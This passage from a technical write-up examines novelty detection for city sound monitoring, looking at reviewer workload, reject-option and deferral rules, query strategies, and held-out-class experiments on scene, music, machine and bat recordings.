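After the city chooses a novelty score, a person still has to listen to the clips the detector flags. Nearly all street sounds are ordinary, so the listening time depends mainly on how often the detector flags ordinary sounds by mistake.

### One microphone, one day

Suppose the software cuts the street microphone's audio into five-second windows, which makes 17,280 a day. An unknown class occurs in 0.1% of them, or about 17. The detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

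unknown windows flagged = 17,280 × 0.001 × 0.80 ≈ 14

other windows flagged = 17,280 × 0.999 × 0.05 ≈ 863

The reviewer receives 877 clips a day from one microphone, and fewer than 2% of them contain an unknown sound. At 4.8 seconds per clip, the pace in one timed trial, reviewing them takes 70 minutes, or about five minutes per unknown clip found. Fifty microphones would require more than 58 hours of listening a day.

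| False-alarm rate | Clips sent | Unknown among them | Minutes of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,740 | 14 | 139 |
| 5% | 877 | 14 | 70 |
| 1% | 186 | 14 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 14 | 2.5 |

Raising the catch rate from 80% to 100% would add three or four clips to the queue, which is about 17 seconds of reviewing. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would save 55 minutes.

Some standard measures are insensitive to this. *Online Active Learning for Sound Event Detection* (Lindsey, Shah and colleagues, 2023) scores detectors on New York street recordings by a weighted average of their two error rates, with the miss rate counting three times as much as the false-alarm rate. The detector above would score 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.16. A detector that misses 30% of unknowns and wrongly flags 1% of other clips would score 0.23, which is worse, yet it would send reviewers 185 clips containing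 12 unknowns, while the first would send 877 containing 14. The measure suits the paper's target, human speech, which occurs in 36% of its clips, but is a poor guide when the target occurs in 0.1%.

The assumed catch rate is probably too high. Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of known inputs pass, which gives the 5% false-alarm rate used here. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, report that 60% to 96% of unknown inputs also pass at this threshold on OpenOOD, an image benchmark. At those rates the reviewer would hear between one and seven of the street's 17 unknown windows, and the queue would be almost the same length.

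The pace may also be optimistic. At the port of Valencia, Naranjo-Alcazar, Grau-Haro and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Machine Listening Projects*, budgeted 30 minutes a day for each labeller to annotate 40 ten-second clips. That is 45 seconds a clip, which includes marking where each sound started and stopped. At that pace, 877 clips would take about 11 hours.

But 17 windows are less than a minute and a half of audio, and may all come from one visit by the vacuum excavator. The software can merge neighbouring flagged windows into one item, which shortens the queue if false alarms also come in runs. Windows of the same machine have similar embeddings, so the detector will probably catch most of a visit or almost none of it, rather than 80% of every visit.

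### When a review is worth its cost

The theory of when a classifier should decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow in 1957, as Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) recount in *Classification with Reject Option*. Let a wrong label cost 1 and a review cost c. Logging the most probable class has an expected cost of 1 − max p(k), so the software should ask a person when

1 − max p(k) > c.

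*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example. At that value, a classifier answers only when its top probability is above 0.8, so the excavator clip that was labelled a jackhammer with probability 0.56 would go to the reviewer.

Chow's rule is optimal if the class probabilities are correct, but they cannot be correct for a sound whose class is not on the classifier's list. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could belong to several known classes, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. Softmax probabilities support only ambiguity rejection.

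Learning to defer also takes account of the reviewer's mistakes. In the version in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), the system should hand over an input when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the cost of asking. If each error costs 1, the condition is

P(model wrong) − P(reviewer wrong) > c.

If the model errs half the time on a faint clip and the reviewer errs 40% of the time, the difference is 0.1. With c = 0.2, the clip is not worth sending, however uncertain the model is. The model is always wrong on the excavator, so if the reviewer errs 10% of the time, the difference is 0.9 and the clip is worth sending. Chow's rule is the special case in which the reviewer never errs.

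The two error rates are hard to estimate. Past reviews can supply them for faint jackhammers, but not for excavators, which don't appear in those reviews until somebody has found one.

### A fixed budget needs only a ranking

A city would struggle to decide how many minutes of listening are worth spending to prevent one wrong log entry, but it knows how many minutes it can pay for. The bounded-coverage model described in *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) suits this situation. It seeks the highest accuracy on the inputs the classifier answers while limiting how many it may decline.

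With a budget of 200 clips a day, or 16 minutes, the software sorts the day's windows by novelty score and sends the top 200 to reviewers. The threshold is then the 200th clip's score, which changes from day to day. Only the order of the scores affects the queue, so they don't need to be meaningful as probabilities.

However, the reviewer hears only the top of the ranking, while AUROC averages over all of it. Suppose detector A ranks half of the unknown windows above everything else and scatters the other half at random, for an AUROC of 0.75. Detector B scatters all the unknown windows at random among the top 20% of the ordinary ones, for an AUROC of 0.90. In the top 200 clips, the reviewer finds about nine unknown windows with A and one with B. A team that can review only a fixed number of clips should therefore compare detectors by how many unknown windows those clips contain.

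The budget also limits the reviewer's workload when false alarms rise. If a new microphone pushed the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, a fixed threshold would send 3,466 clips, or 4.6 hours of work. The ranking would still send 200, though most of them may be jackhammers recorded on the new microphone.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study a similar problem on social platforms, where posts arrive unevenly and the number of available reviewers varies. Their rule sends a post to review if the loss that a review would prevent exceeds a penalty that grows with the number of similar posts already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also makes the penalty for asking a reviewer depend on the state of the queue. On the street, such a rule would admit the first few odd jackhammers and hold back the rest, leaving room in the queue for the excavator.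 Neither paper tests its rule on sound.

### Query strategies, and a new class that never comes up

Novelty ranking is one of several query strategies. Most of the others come from active learning, which usually aims to improve a classifier on its known classes with few labels. The goal can instead be to find as many classes as possible in as few clips as possible, which *Novel class identification* (Kath, Gouvea and Sonntag, 2026) treats as a separate task.

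A one-dimensional example shows how much the two aims can differ. Suppose the embedding is a single number z, with engine clips around −2 and jackhammer clips around +2. The logits are −z for engine and z for jackhammer, so the probability of jackhammer is 1/(1 + exp(−2z)). The excavator's clips all fall at +6.

**Least confidence** sends the reviewer the clips with the lowest top probability. A clip at 0, halfway between the classes, has a top probability of 0.5, a typical jackhammer has 0.98, and the excavator has 0.99999, so the excavator is last in the queue. The reviewer never hears it as long as 200 less certain clips arrive each day, and faint and overlapping sounds easily produce that many. Retraining doesn't help, because the new labels are all for clips near 0 and adjust the boundary there. The usual variants, margin and entropy, fail in the same way.

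The clip at 0 is uncertain, and the clip at +6, an excavator, is new. Distance to the nearest class mean separates them, because it is 2 for the first clip and 4 for the second. Energy ranks the excavator as the most familiar clip, so it can't be used to tell the new clip from the uncertain one.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use conformal prediction, which can distinguish ambiguity from novelty. For each possible label, the method computes the share of comparison clips that fit their own label no better than the new clip fits this one, and it keeps the label if that share exceeds a chosen level ε. Suppose 10% of the training clips lie at least 2 units from their own class mean and none lies as far as 4. With ε = 0.05, the clip at 0 keeps both labels, so it is ambiguous, while the excavator keeps none, which suggests it is novel. If recording conditions stay the same, at most a share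 ε of known clips will lose all their labels, so ε caps the false-alarm rate. But the smallest possible share is one over the number of clips compared, counting the new one. With 250 training clips that is about 0.4%, so if a team set ε to 0.1% to get that false-alarm rate, the method would never flag any clip as novel.

**Most confidence** sends reviewers the highest-scoring clips for a class, usually to confirm detections. It would put the excavator at the top of the jackhammer list, and reviewers would be unlikely to see any new sound that scores low for every class.

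**Score-quantile sampling** divides the clips by confidence into bands with equal numbers of clips, then draws the same number from each band. With ten bands and 20 clips from each, the reviewer would hear an excavator window about once every five days.

**Model disagreement** sends reviewers the clips that two models label differently. *Hybrid Disagreement-Diversity Active Learning for Bioacoustic Sound Event Detection* (Zhang and Virtanen, 2025) pairs a neural network with a classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled clip, and counts the classes on which the two differ. The excavator's nearest labelled clip is a jackhammer, so both models wrongly label it a jackhammer and this strategy misses it too.

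**Diversity** sampling spreads the labels over the embedding space. In farthest-first traversal, the next clip is

x = argmax over unlabelled x of [min over chosen s of d(x, s)],

meaning the clip whose nearest already chosen neighbour is farthest away. This picks the excavator early. It would pick a gust of wind at −9 even earlier, and Zhang and Virtanen warn that the method may select noisy clips when the sounds of interest are sparse. TypiClust, one of the baselines that McEwen, Kurinchi-Vendhan and colleagues (2026) used in *BioDCASE*, a competition on wildlife sound, goes the other way and takes the most typical clip from each cluster.

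Teams can combine these rules. *Active Learning for Sound Event Detection* (Zhao, Heittola and Virtanen, 2020) ranks clips by disagreement first and breaks ties by distance. Such combinations tend to do better in simulations. In this example, reviewers would still not reach the excavator until they had reviewed all the clips with disagreements.

**Clustering** can let a reviewer label many clips at once. The software groups the flagged clips by embedding, plays the reviewer the most central clip of each group (the medoid), and copies the answer to the rest. If the 877 flagged clips fell into 40 groups, the reviewer could hear three from each in under ten minutes. In one case study in *A Self-Supervised Approach for Minimal-Annotation Hydroacoustic Data Exploration* (2026), an annotator took about an hour to sort all the clusters from a set of underwater recordings into classes, including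 five unknown ones, but precision was limited for several classes. Copying labels also copies mistakes. If a cluster contains 200 rattling shutters and 14 excavator clips, and the medoid is a shutter, the excavator clips are labelled as shutters too. Playing a clip from the edge of each cluster as well as the medoid can catch some of these errors.

### What to put in front of the reviewer

A five-second window may contain only the middle of a sound, and people sometimes struggle to recognise part of an event. Zhao and colleagues therefore cut recordings where the sound changes. They compare the average embedding of the half-second before each moment with that of the half-second after, and cut where the difference peaks. A system with fixed windows can instead offer the ten seconds on either side, in which a reviewer might hear a truck pull up. Playing all 25 seconds every time would turn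 16 minutes of listening into 83, so the extra audio should be available on request.

A spectrogram lets the reviewer spot a short event without waiting for it to play, and shows whether a hum is steady or pulsing. *Machine Learning for Passive Acoustic Wildlife Monitoring* presents a screen that the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) built for a rainforest survey competition, with a spectrogram and playback beside a list of species.

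The reviewer also needs something to compare the clip with. Few people could name a vacuum excavator by ear, but many could tell that a clip does not match the three nearest jackhammer clips in the training set. Showing those clips is probably safer than showing the model's label, which a tired reviewer may accept without checking.

The form should allow four answers, because each has a different consequence:

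- *Known class.* The clip was a false alarm. It becomes a training example, which is especially useful if it came from a new microphone.
- *New class.* The reviewer names the sound or matches it to an earlier unnamed one.
- *No event.* The clip becomes an example of background.
- *Cannot tell.* The clip goes into neither the training set nor the reject examples.

Since street sounds overlap, the reviewer must be able to choose a known class and a new one for the same clip.

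Without an "unsure" option, reviewers would have to guess at clips they can't identify, which are common because many query strategies select confusing clips. In *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, a review of 164 studies, McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026) note that annotators sometimes have to skip such clips or mark them as uncertain. In Valencia, Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues added a class called "Doubt" and had labellers return to those clips after every ten rounds. Labellers could also propose missing classes, which were added in the next round. The team met for half an hour each week to announce the additions and settle disagreements about criteria. After five months they had used 171 labels.

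### Sampling the audio that nobody flagged

Reviewers hear only the windows the detector flags, so they find its false alarms but none of its misses. On the example street, 16,403 windows a day go unflagged, and three or four of them contain an unknown sound. Someone has to listen to a sample of the unflagged windows to estimate how many unknown sounds the detector misses.

Vishwakarma and colleagues' system sends each unflagged input to the expert with a small probability p and counts every unknown found this way as 1/p missed ones, which gives an unbiased estimate of the number missed. With p = 1%, this adds 164 clips, or 13 minutes, to the day's work. But the reviewer would find a missed unknown only about once a month, and it would then count as 100. If a day's sample contains no unknowns, the 95% upper confidence limit is still nearly 300 missed windows. A month of such samples would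 lower the limit to about ten a day.

If most missed unknowns score just below the threshold, the team can get a less noisy estimate from the same 164 clips by sampling unevenly. It might draw 100 clips from the 1,000 unflagged windows with the highest novelty scores and 64 from the remaining 15,403. Each unknown found in the first group then counts as 10, and each one found in the second counts as about 241. The second group is still needed because the excavator may have a low novelty score.

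Vishwakarma and colleagues also use these labels to set the threshold. Their system starts by sending every input to the expert. It relaxes the threshold only when an upper confidence limit on the share of unknown inputs that slip through is below a target such as 5%. This guarantee is attractive, but by their formula it takes thousands of unknown examples for the limit to fall that low. One of their simulations had 20% unknown inputs, whereas the street produces 17 windows a day. A follow-up, *ASAT* (2025), adjusts the novelty score as well as the threshold, but assumes that the experts' labels are correct and leaves changes in recording conditions to future work.

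The random sample can also be used to measure the classifier's accuracy. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell argue that labels from a query strategy are unsuitable for this, because the strategy is designed to pick unusual clips. They divide the expert's budget into training and validation parts, and found that studies almost never count the validation part.

Correcting for the selection of clips afterwards works only sometimes. In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) took 1,620 labelled recordings of places, hid most of the labels, and tried to estimate the classifier's true accuracy from the rest. Random samples gave estimates that were right on average but varied widely between draws. Giving more weight to clips that resembled the whole collection removed most of the error for samples chosen by farthest-first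 traversal. The same weighting overestimated accuracy for cluster medoids and did not improve the estimate for clips chosen by uncertainty. Those clips had no known selection probability to compute a weight from, so the team has to set the sampling probabilities before anyone starts listening.

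## Experiments that hold whole classes out of training

Researchers cannot record next year's street sounds in advance, so they treat some known classes as unknown. They remove those classes from a labelled collection, train a classifier on the rest, and test it on clips from both the removed and the remaining classes. The city, for example, could leave jackhammers out of its monitor's training set.

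Known accuracy and unknown accuracy measure how a system performs at a fixed threshold. Known accuracy is the share of clips from known classes that the system labels correctly, so a siren counts as an error whether the system labels it a horn or rejects it. Unknown accuracy is the share of clips from held-out classes that the system rejects. A stricter threshold raises unknown accuracy and lowers known accuracy, so either can be high at the expense of the other.

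The experiments below all use clips with a single label, which are easier to handle than the overlapping sounds of a real street. Their main weakness is that the researchers chose which classes to treat as unknown. A researcher who holds sirens out of training will probably report better detection than one who holds out jackhammers, even if both use the same software.

### The 2019 scene challenge

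The 2019 edition of DCASE, a recurring sound recognition competition, included an open-set task (Mesaros, Heittola and Virtanen, *Acoustic Scene Classification in DCASE 2019 Challenge*, 2019). The task used ten acoustic scenes, which are types of place such as an airport, a tram or an urban park. For each ten-second clip, a system had to name one of these scenes or answer "unknown".

According to DCASE's task page, *Acoustic scene classification*, teams received 14,400 clips of the ten scenes, recorded in ten European cities, and 1,450 clips of other places to use as reject examples. The organisers warned that the reject examples lacked variety and that systems might overfit to them. The final test used 20 hours of audio from 12 cities. Its unknown clips came from environments absent from the teams' data, so they were unknown unknowns even for teams that had trained on the reject examples.

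The score was the plain average of known and unknown accuracy, so a program that answers "unknown" to every clip gets 50%. The best of the 19 entries scored 67.4%. It labelled a clip unknown if the highest class probability was below 0.4, which gave 81.8% accuracy on unknown clips and 53.1% on known ones. In that year's closed-set task, which used the same ten scenes, the best system reached 85.2%. Different teams built the two systems, but much of the gap between 53.1% and 85.2% is probably due to known clips being labelled unknown.

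One team noticed that this score favours aggressive rejection and set its threshold at the highest value in its validation data. Its system rejected up to 91% of the unknown clips but correctly named only 30% of the known ones. Of the 20 systems, including the organisers' baseline, only six scored higher on known clips than on unknown ones. Weighting known and unknown clips equally suits a competition, but not a street deployment where 0.1% of audio windows contain an unknown sound.

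DCASE withheld the labels of the final test, which should have stopped teams from tuning on its unknowns. But it also ran a public leaderboard on a small subset of similar data that included unknown scenes, so a team could have tried several thresholds and kept the one that scored best.

### Comparing methods or comparing thresholds

Kwiatkowska and colleagues returned to this data in 2020. They could use only the labelled development clips, and trained a small network on the ten known scenes. Their results show how much depends on the threshold alone.

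| Method | Known accuracy | Unknown accuracy | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, threshold 0.5 | 63.8% | 35.9% | 49.9% | 68.7 |
| Softmax, threshold 0.6 | 55.3% | 56.5% | 55.9% | 68.7 |
| Softmax, threshold 0.7 | 45.8% | 76.2% | 61.0% | 68.7 |
| OpenMax | 46.7% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 71.1 |
| Class-conditioned autoencoder | 60.2% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 85.5 |

The three softmax rows come from the same network and the same ranking of the clips, and differ only in their threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 added 11 points to the average, while replacing softmax at 0.5 with OpenMax added four. OpenMax therefore had a higher average than softmax at 0.5 but a lower one than softmax at 0.7, and the two methods have similar AUROC. At 0.5, softmax scored slightly worse than a program that rejects everything.

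The autoencoder's lead is more convincing because it appears in both the average and the AUROC. However, Kwiatkowska and colleagues set its threshold by hand, and the clips they set aside for tuning had the same mix of classes as the rest, so those clips probably included unknown scenes. A city would have no such clips to tune on. This problem does not affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

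*TAU Urban Acoustic Scenes 2019 Openset, Development dataset* (Mesaros, Heittola and Virtanen, 2019) lists beach, library, office and public event as its four unknown scenes. The first three come from a collection published in 2017, while the known scenes date from 2018. The organisers list a single recording device for the whole set, but the places and years differ. A detector might therefore respond partly to the collection a clip came from, and its results would then overstate how well it detects unknown scenes.

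Kwiatkowska and colleagues found no clear gain from adding reject examples to the training set. With softmax at 0.7, adding them lowered unknown accuracy from 76.2% to 66.4%. This is surprising because there were only four unknown scenes, and the reject examples probably came from the same four as the test unknowns, which should have made the task easy. One possible explanation is that a network struggles to learn a single "unknown" class containing scenes as different as a beach and a library.

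### Unlabelled recordings of the unknown classes

You et al. used the same network design and way of splitting the data to test their two losses, which pull each known class into a compact cluster. AUROC rose from 68.7 to 74.6, but at a threshold of 0.5 the average of the two accuracies rose only from 49.9% to 50.9%.

They then pre-trained the network without labels. They made altered copies of each clip, for example by adding noise, changing the volume or filtering out some frequencies, and trained the network to place copies of the same clip close together in the embedding space and different clips far apart. After 5,000 passes through the data, they fine-tuned the network on the labelled known scenes. AUROC rose to 78.2, still below the 2020 autoencoder's 85.5.

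At the 0.5 threshold, this system recognised 84.5% of the known clips as known (2,783 of 3,293) and 42.3% of the unknown clips as unknown (146 of 345). The first figure includes clips that the system accepted but assigned to the wrong scene, so it is not known accuracy. At those rates, the reviewer for the example street, with its 17,280 windows a day, would receive about 2,700 clips a day, seven of them unknown. Listening to them at 4.8 seconds each would take more than three and a half hours. You and colleagues write that the detection of unknowns does not yet meet industrial requirements.

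The pre-training also weakens the claim that the unknown classes were new to the network. You et al. pre-trained it on all the audio from the challenge, including the leaderboard and evaluation folders, which contain unknown scenes. The network had no labels for these scenes, but it had already trained on recordings of them. You et al. also chose the pre-trained weights with the lowest loss on test data.

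A city could legitimately do the same with the months of unlabelled audio its microphones record. If a vacuum excavator worked on the street during that time, its sound would be in the pre-training data, and the result would be a fair estimate of how well the monitor would flag the machine on its next visit. It would be a less reliable estimate for a machine that first arrives after pre-training. The same limitation applies to results from large pre-trained networks, because their training data may contain almost any sound that a researcher later holds out.

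### Near and far unknowns

A near unknown closely resembles one of the known classes, and a far unknown does not. Two music experiments by You et al. show how much this difference can affect detection. The first held out metal from the ten genres of GTZAN, a standard music collection. The second held out Susimga Tori, one of four regional styles of Korean folk song. With pre-training and both extra losses, AUROC was 82.7 for metal and 60.3 for Susimga Tori. Without pre-training, AUROC for Susimga Tori was 46.1, slightly worse than guessing.

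The network tended to label Susimga songs as Gyeong Tori, one of the known styles. You et al. explain that the two styles have similar pitches but differ in how the pitch moves over time, which their network captures poorly. The same network labelled 86% of the known songs correctly, so its accuracy on known styles was not a sign of whether it would detect a fourth.

Morgan and Braasch tested open-set methods on bird calls and other environmental sounds, all with distinctive time-frequency patterns. According to the American Institute of Physics, they used two types of unknown data, one made up of several unambiguous sound classes. Testing different types is sensible because unambiguous classes with distinctive patterns are probably among the easier ones to reject.

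### Fifteen machines and attention pooling

Hofmann and colleagues ran one experiment on sound alongside their work on text. They used 990 clips of 10 to 12 seconds from each of 15 machines. They trained a network to recognise seven of the machines and used the other eight as unknowns. The network classified the known machines with 97.6% accuracy.

Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average over a clip with attention pooling. The network cuts the spectrogram into 128 patches and computes an embedding z(s) of 32 numbers for each patch s. Attention pooling takes a weighted average:

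pooled = Σ v(s) × z(s), with v(s) = exp(β × w·z(s)) / Σ exp(β × w·z(t)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all patches t. Here w is a learned direction in the embedding space, and β controls how strongly the weights favour patches that lie along it. The software computes w·pooled for the new clip and for all the training clips together, and squares the difference. It repeats this for many directions and adds up the results. If β is 0, every patch gets the same weight, and with as many directions as the embedding has numbers, the sum becomes the Mahalanobis distance between plain averages.

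Suppose a ten-second clip has one patch per second, and w·z is 3 for the two patches that contain an unfamiliar noise and 0 for the eight that contain only familiar sound. The plain average of w·z is 0.6. With β = 1, attention pooling gives the two noise patches a weight of exp(3) = 20.1 each before normalising and the other eight a weight of 1 each, so the pooled value is 2.5. If the training clips have a value of 0, the squared difference between this clip and the training clips is 6.3 with attention pooling and 0.36 with the plain average.

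If w·z were −3 for the noise, the noise would get almost no weight, and the pooled value would be −0.04. The method therefore needs many directions, and Hofmann and colleagues used 128 groups of eight in the audio experiment. Training adjusts the directions so that, along each one, known clips stay close to the overall pooled value. An extra term in the loss stops w from shrinking to zero, which would make every difference zero.

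On the machine recordings, AP-OOD had an AUROC of 92.9 and an FPR95 of 22%, compared with an FPR95 of 36% for the softmax score. Hofmann and colleagues count known clips as positives, so an FPR95 of 22% means that AP-OOD caught 78% of the unknown machines while wrongly flagging 5% of the known ones. These rates are close to the 80% and 5% assumed in the example of one microphone and one day, so those assumptions are achievable under good conditions.

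But the conditions were good, because the network had hundreds of clips for each known machine and every clip had a machine in it. How well the result carries over to other machines depends on how closely the eight held-out machines resembled the seven in training. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a large share of plausible unknown inputs always remains untested.

### One, two or four examples per class

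*An Open-Set Recognition and Few-Shot Learning Dataset for Audio Event Classification* (Naranjo-Alcazar, Perez-Castanos and colleagues, 2020) introduces a dataset for recognising sounds from very few examples, such as a particular doorbell that a homeowner may record only once or twice. It has 24 classes of alarm, such as doorbells and fire alarms, and ten classes of unwanted household sound, including coughs, door slams and running water. Each class has 40 four-second clips.

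The experiments varied the number of training examples per alarm (one, two or four) independently of the number of unwanted classes included in training (all ten, five or none). With all 24 alarms as known classes, the openness was 0, 0.04 or 0.09, respectively. The classifier was a small network on top of YAMNet, a pre-trained sound model. It reported an alarm if its highest output exceeded 0.5 and otherwise rejected the clip.

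| Examples per class | Known accuracy, no unwanted sounds in training | Unknown accuracy | Known accuracy, five unwanted classes in training | Unknown accuracy on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 47.3% | 65.6% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 41.7% | 79.3% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 92.0% | 36.5% | 91.0% | 87.4% |

When training included no unwanted sounds, adding examples made the system better at naming alarms but worse at rejecting everything else. The same happened with OpenL3 embeddings, where accuracy on unknown sounds fell from 39.6% with one example to 26.1% with four. This is likely because every training clip was an alarm, so the network had no example for which all its outputs should be low. Further training probably raised its outputs for all sounds, so more unwanted sounds passed the threshold, which stayed at 0.5. Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues do not report AUROC, so the system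 may still have ranked the clips as well as before. Either way, a team that collects more examples should choose its threshold again afterwards.

Training on five unwanted classes raised the rejection of the other five from a minority of clips to nearly nine in ten, and lowered accuracy on the known classes by about one point. Reject examples did not help in the scene experiments, and the choice of classes probably explains the difference. All the known classes here are alarms and none of the unwanted ones is, so a network that learns to reject coughs as non-alarms can also reject door slams. The experiment never holds out an alarm, so it does not test the near unknown that a household would most want the system to catch, a new smoke detector that sounds like the doorbell.

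Training on many reject examples can also make a classifier worse at naming known sounds when it has few examples of them. With one example per alarm and all ten unwanted classes in training, the OpenL3 version rejected 99.8% of the unwanted clips but named only 13.8% of the alarms correctly. With five unwanted classes, it named 57.7% correctly. The YAMNet version changed much less, naming 64.4% correctly with ten unwanted classes and 65.6% with five. Both models had already been trained on AudioSet, a large, general sound collection that very likely includes coughs and door slams, so the unknown sounds were new to the classifier but probably not to the network beneath it.

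### Whether embeddings can separate new species

Labelling flagged clips in groups works only if clips of the same new class lie close together in the embedding space. In *Clustering and Novel Class Recognition*, Kather, Ghani and Stowell (2025) tested whether they do, using 15 pre-trained models of animal sound. They removed each model's classifier and computed embeddings for 11 bird classes from coffee farms in Colombia and Costa Rica and 18 frog classes from Brazil.

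In one test, a standard algorithm divided the embeddings, without using labels, into as many clusters as there were classes. The researchers then compared the clusters with the true species on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models trained on labelled sounds averaged 0.42 on the birds and 0.49 on the frogs, while models trained mainly on unlabelled audio averaged 0.26 and 0.41. With scores this low, many clusters would mix several species, even though the algorithm was given the number of classes, which an operator would not know.

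The other test used labels for the new species. A classifier gave each clip the most common label among its 15 nearest labelled neighbours. Models trained with labels averaged 70% accuracy on birds and 67% on frogs, while the others averaged 62% and 68%. Perch and BirdNET, which had trained on thousands of bird classes, led on birds by a wide margin. Three versions of AVES, a model that first learns from unlabelled audio, did best on frogs. The best choice of model therefore probably depends on whether an operator expects new birds or new frogs.

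The bird results may also overstate how well the models handle new classes. Kather and colleagues say that none of the models had trained on the selected classes, but they also describe the bird recordings as in-domain for BirdNET and Perch. The frogs are a harder test, although the researchers removed clips in which annotated frog calls overlapped. Every class had more than 150 annotations, so the study does not cover classes with little data. The models also did not have to reject anything, so good clustering here does not show that a novelty score would flag the new species.

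### Falling back to a coarser class

When a system can't name a sound exactly, it may still place it in a broader group. *ChiroEcho* (Ghani, Eversteijn and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to European bats. Its collection has 11,517 recordings of 35 species, but 48 species are native to the study area. The classifier slows each recording down tenfold, which makes the ultrasonic calls audible, and cuts it into 20-second segments. A shared network feeds two output layers, one for the 35 species and one for their 11 genera (groups of closely related species).

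A rule combines the genus with the recording's location:

1. Take each genus whose score exceeds a threshold set by the user.
2. Look up how many species of that genus live in the region.
3. If there is only one, report that species, with the genus score as its confidence.
4. Otherwise, report whatever the species layer predicted.

Only one species of *Plecotus* lives in Cyprus, for example, so the lookup labels any *Plecotus* call recorded there as *P. kolombatovici*, which is not in the training data. The lookup covers 11 combinations of genus and region and adds six species, which raises the number of species covered from 35 to 41 out of 48.

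To test the rule, Ghani and colleagues trained a separate model without two species of *Pipistrellus* and then ran all the recordings of those species through it. The species layer, which had no class for either bat, labelled 41 of the 44 segments (93.2%) of the Madeira pipistrelle, *P. maderensis*, as a known relative, *P. pipistrellus*. For Kuhl's pipistrelle, *P. kuhlii*, the most common label was *P. nathusii*, given to 300 of 803 segments (37.4%). Genus and location together identified the correct species in 95.4% of the Madeira pipistrelle recordings and 69.5% of the Kuhl's pipistrelle recordings.

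The Madeira pipistrelle test used recordings with their real locations. None of the Kuhl's pipistrelle recordings came from Pantelleria, the Italian island where that species is the only *Pipistrellus*, so the researchers assigned that location to all of them. With the location fixed, the lookup always gives the same answer, so both percentages measure only how often the model recognised the genus. The 69.5% is a useful estimate of that, but the test included no recordings from the island, which has its own background noise and other bats.

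Unlike open-set recognition, the rule never reports that a species is new. If a second *Pipistrellus* species reached Madeira, the system would log it as the resident one, with high confidence. The method works for species that biologists already know but have rarely recorded. A city could build something similar with a layer for broad classes such as "construction machine" and a register of street works. If the register listed a vacuum excavator as the only machine on the street that week, the system could name it without any training recordings of one. This would fail if a contractor forgot to register.

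Disagreement between the two layers also signals a likely error. Ghani and colleagues compared the genus layer's answer with the genus of the species layer's top choice. The two matched on 97.7% of test recordings, and species accuracy on those recordings was 91.5%. On the other 2.3%, it was only 32.8%. A reviewer who checks just the disagreements would therefore find mostly errors, but only about 15% of all the errors, because the layers agree on far more recordings.

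Those figures come from the ordinary test, in which the training data included every species. The warning would probably have missed the Madeira pipistrelle, because the species layer nearly always classified it as *P. pipistrellus* and the genus layer nearly always classified it as *Pipistrellus*, so the two layers agreed. Disagreement can reveal confusion across genera, but it is less likely when an unknown species is similar to a known one in the same genus.

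A genus label is still useful when the species label is unreliable. The system's mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks the correct clips for each class, averaged over classes, was 0.92 for genera and 0.69 for species. A reviewer has far fewer species to compare when a clip is marked "some kind of *Myotis*" than when it is marked "unknown".

### Scores that rest on a handful of clips

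Nine of the 35 bat species had fewer than ten segments in the test set. For a species with only one segment, average precision is 1 divided by that segment's position in the ranking. *Myotis davidii*'s only segment ranked first, so it scored 1.000. *Myotis alcathoe* also had one, and its score of 0.019 means that the segment ranked about 53rd. When Ghani and colleagues added the validation data and recomputed the scores, *Plecotus austriacus* fell from 0.825 to 0.374 after going from nine segments to 11, and *Myotis emarginatus* rose from 0.004 to 0.335 after gaining three segments.

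This instability also affects the overall averages. The researchers compared a network first trained on ordinary photographs with one first trained on animal sounds, and the photograph version had the higher mean average precision for species, 0.694 against 0.672. Each species counts for 1/35 of the mean, or 0.029, so the lead would have disappeared if the single *M. davidii* clip had ranked near the bottom.

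Held-out classes can also be small. In You and colleagues' music test, the unknown class was metal, with 27 clips. Pre-training and the extra losses raised unknown accuracy from 22% to 44%, a gain of only six clips. The Madeira pipistrelle test had 44 segments. If each is a separate recording, 95.4% means 42 correct out of 44, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99%.

A large number of clips can come from only a few recordings or places. The 131 Susimga segments are ten-second pieces of recordings that last between one and ten minutes, so they may come from as few as three recordings. In the scene data, each known location supplied five or six minutes of audio, or at least 30 clips. If the unknown scenes followed the same pattern, the 345 unknown test clips represent only about a dozen places. Measuring an 80% catch rate to within five percentage points takes roughly 250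 independent clips, each recorded on a separate occasion.

Testing on more clips of metal would still measure only how well the system rejects metal. Researchers must repeat the experiment with different classes to find out how much the result depends on which ones they chose. Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues did this for the known classes, dividing their 24 alarms into eight groups of three and training a separate system on each. They kept the ten unwanted classes, the number of examples and the openness the same every time. With four examples per alarm, OpenL3 embeddings and no unwanted sounds in training, the systems named nearly every alarm correctly, but their unknown accuracy ranged from 1.7% to 34.3% across the eight groups.

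## Experiments with overlapping sounds and event times

The vacuum excavator will rarely be the only sound on the street. If a dog barks next to it and the classifier gives the bark a score of 0.95, the highest-score rule with a threshold of 0.5 classifies the clip as known, and the reviewer never hears the excavator. A threshold above 0.95 would flag this clip, but also most clips of a dog barking alone.

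This problem is worse on a busy street. If at least one known sound scores above the threshold in 60% of the windows that contain the excavator, the rule can flag at most 40% of those windows, however well it rejects the excavator when no other sound is present.

### How known sounds mask unknown ones

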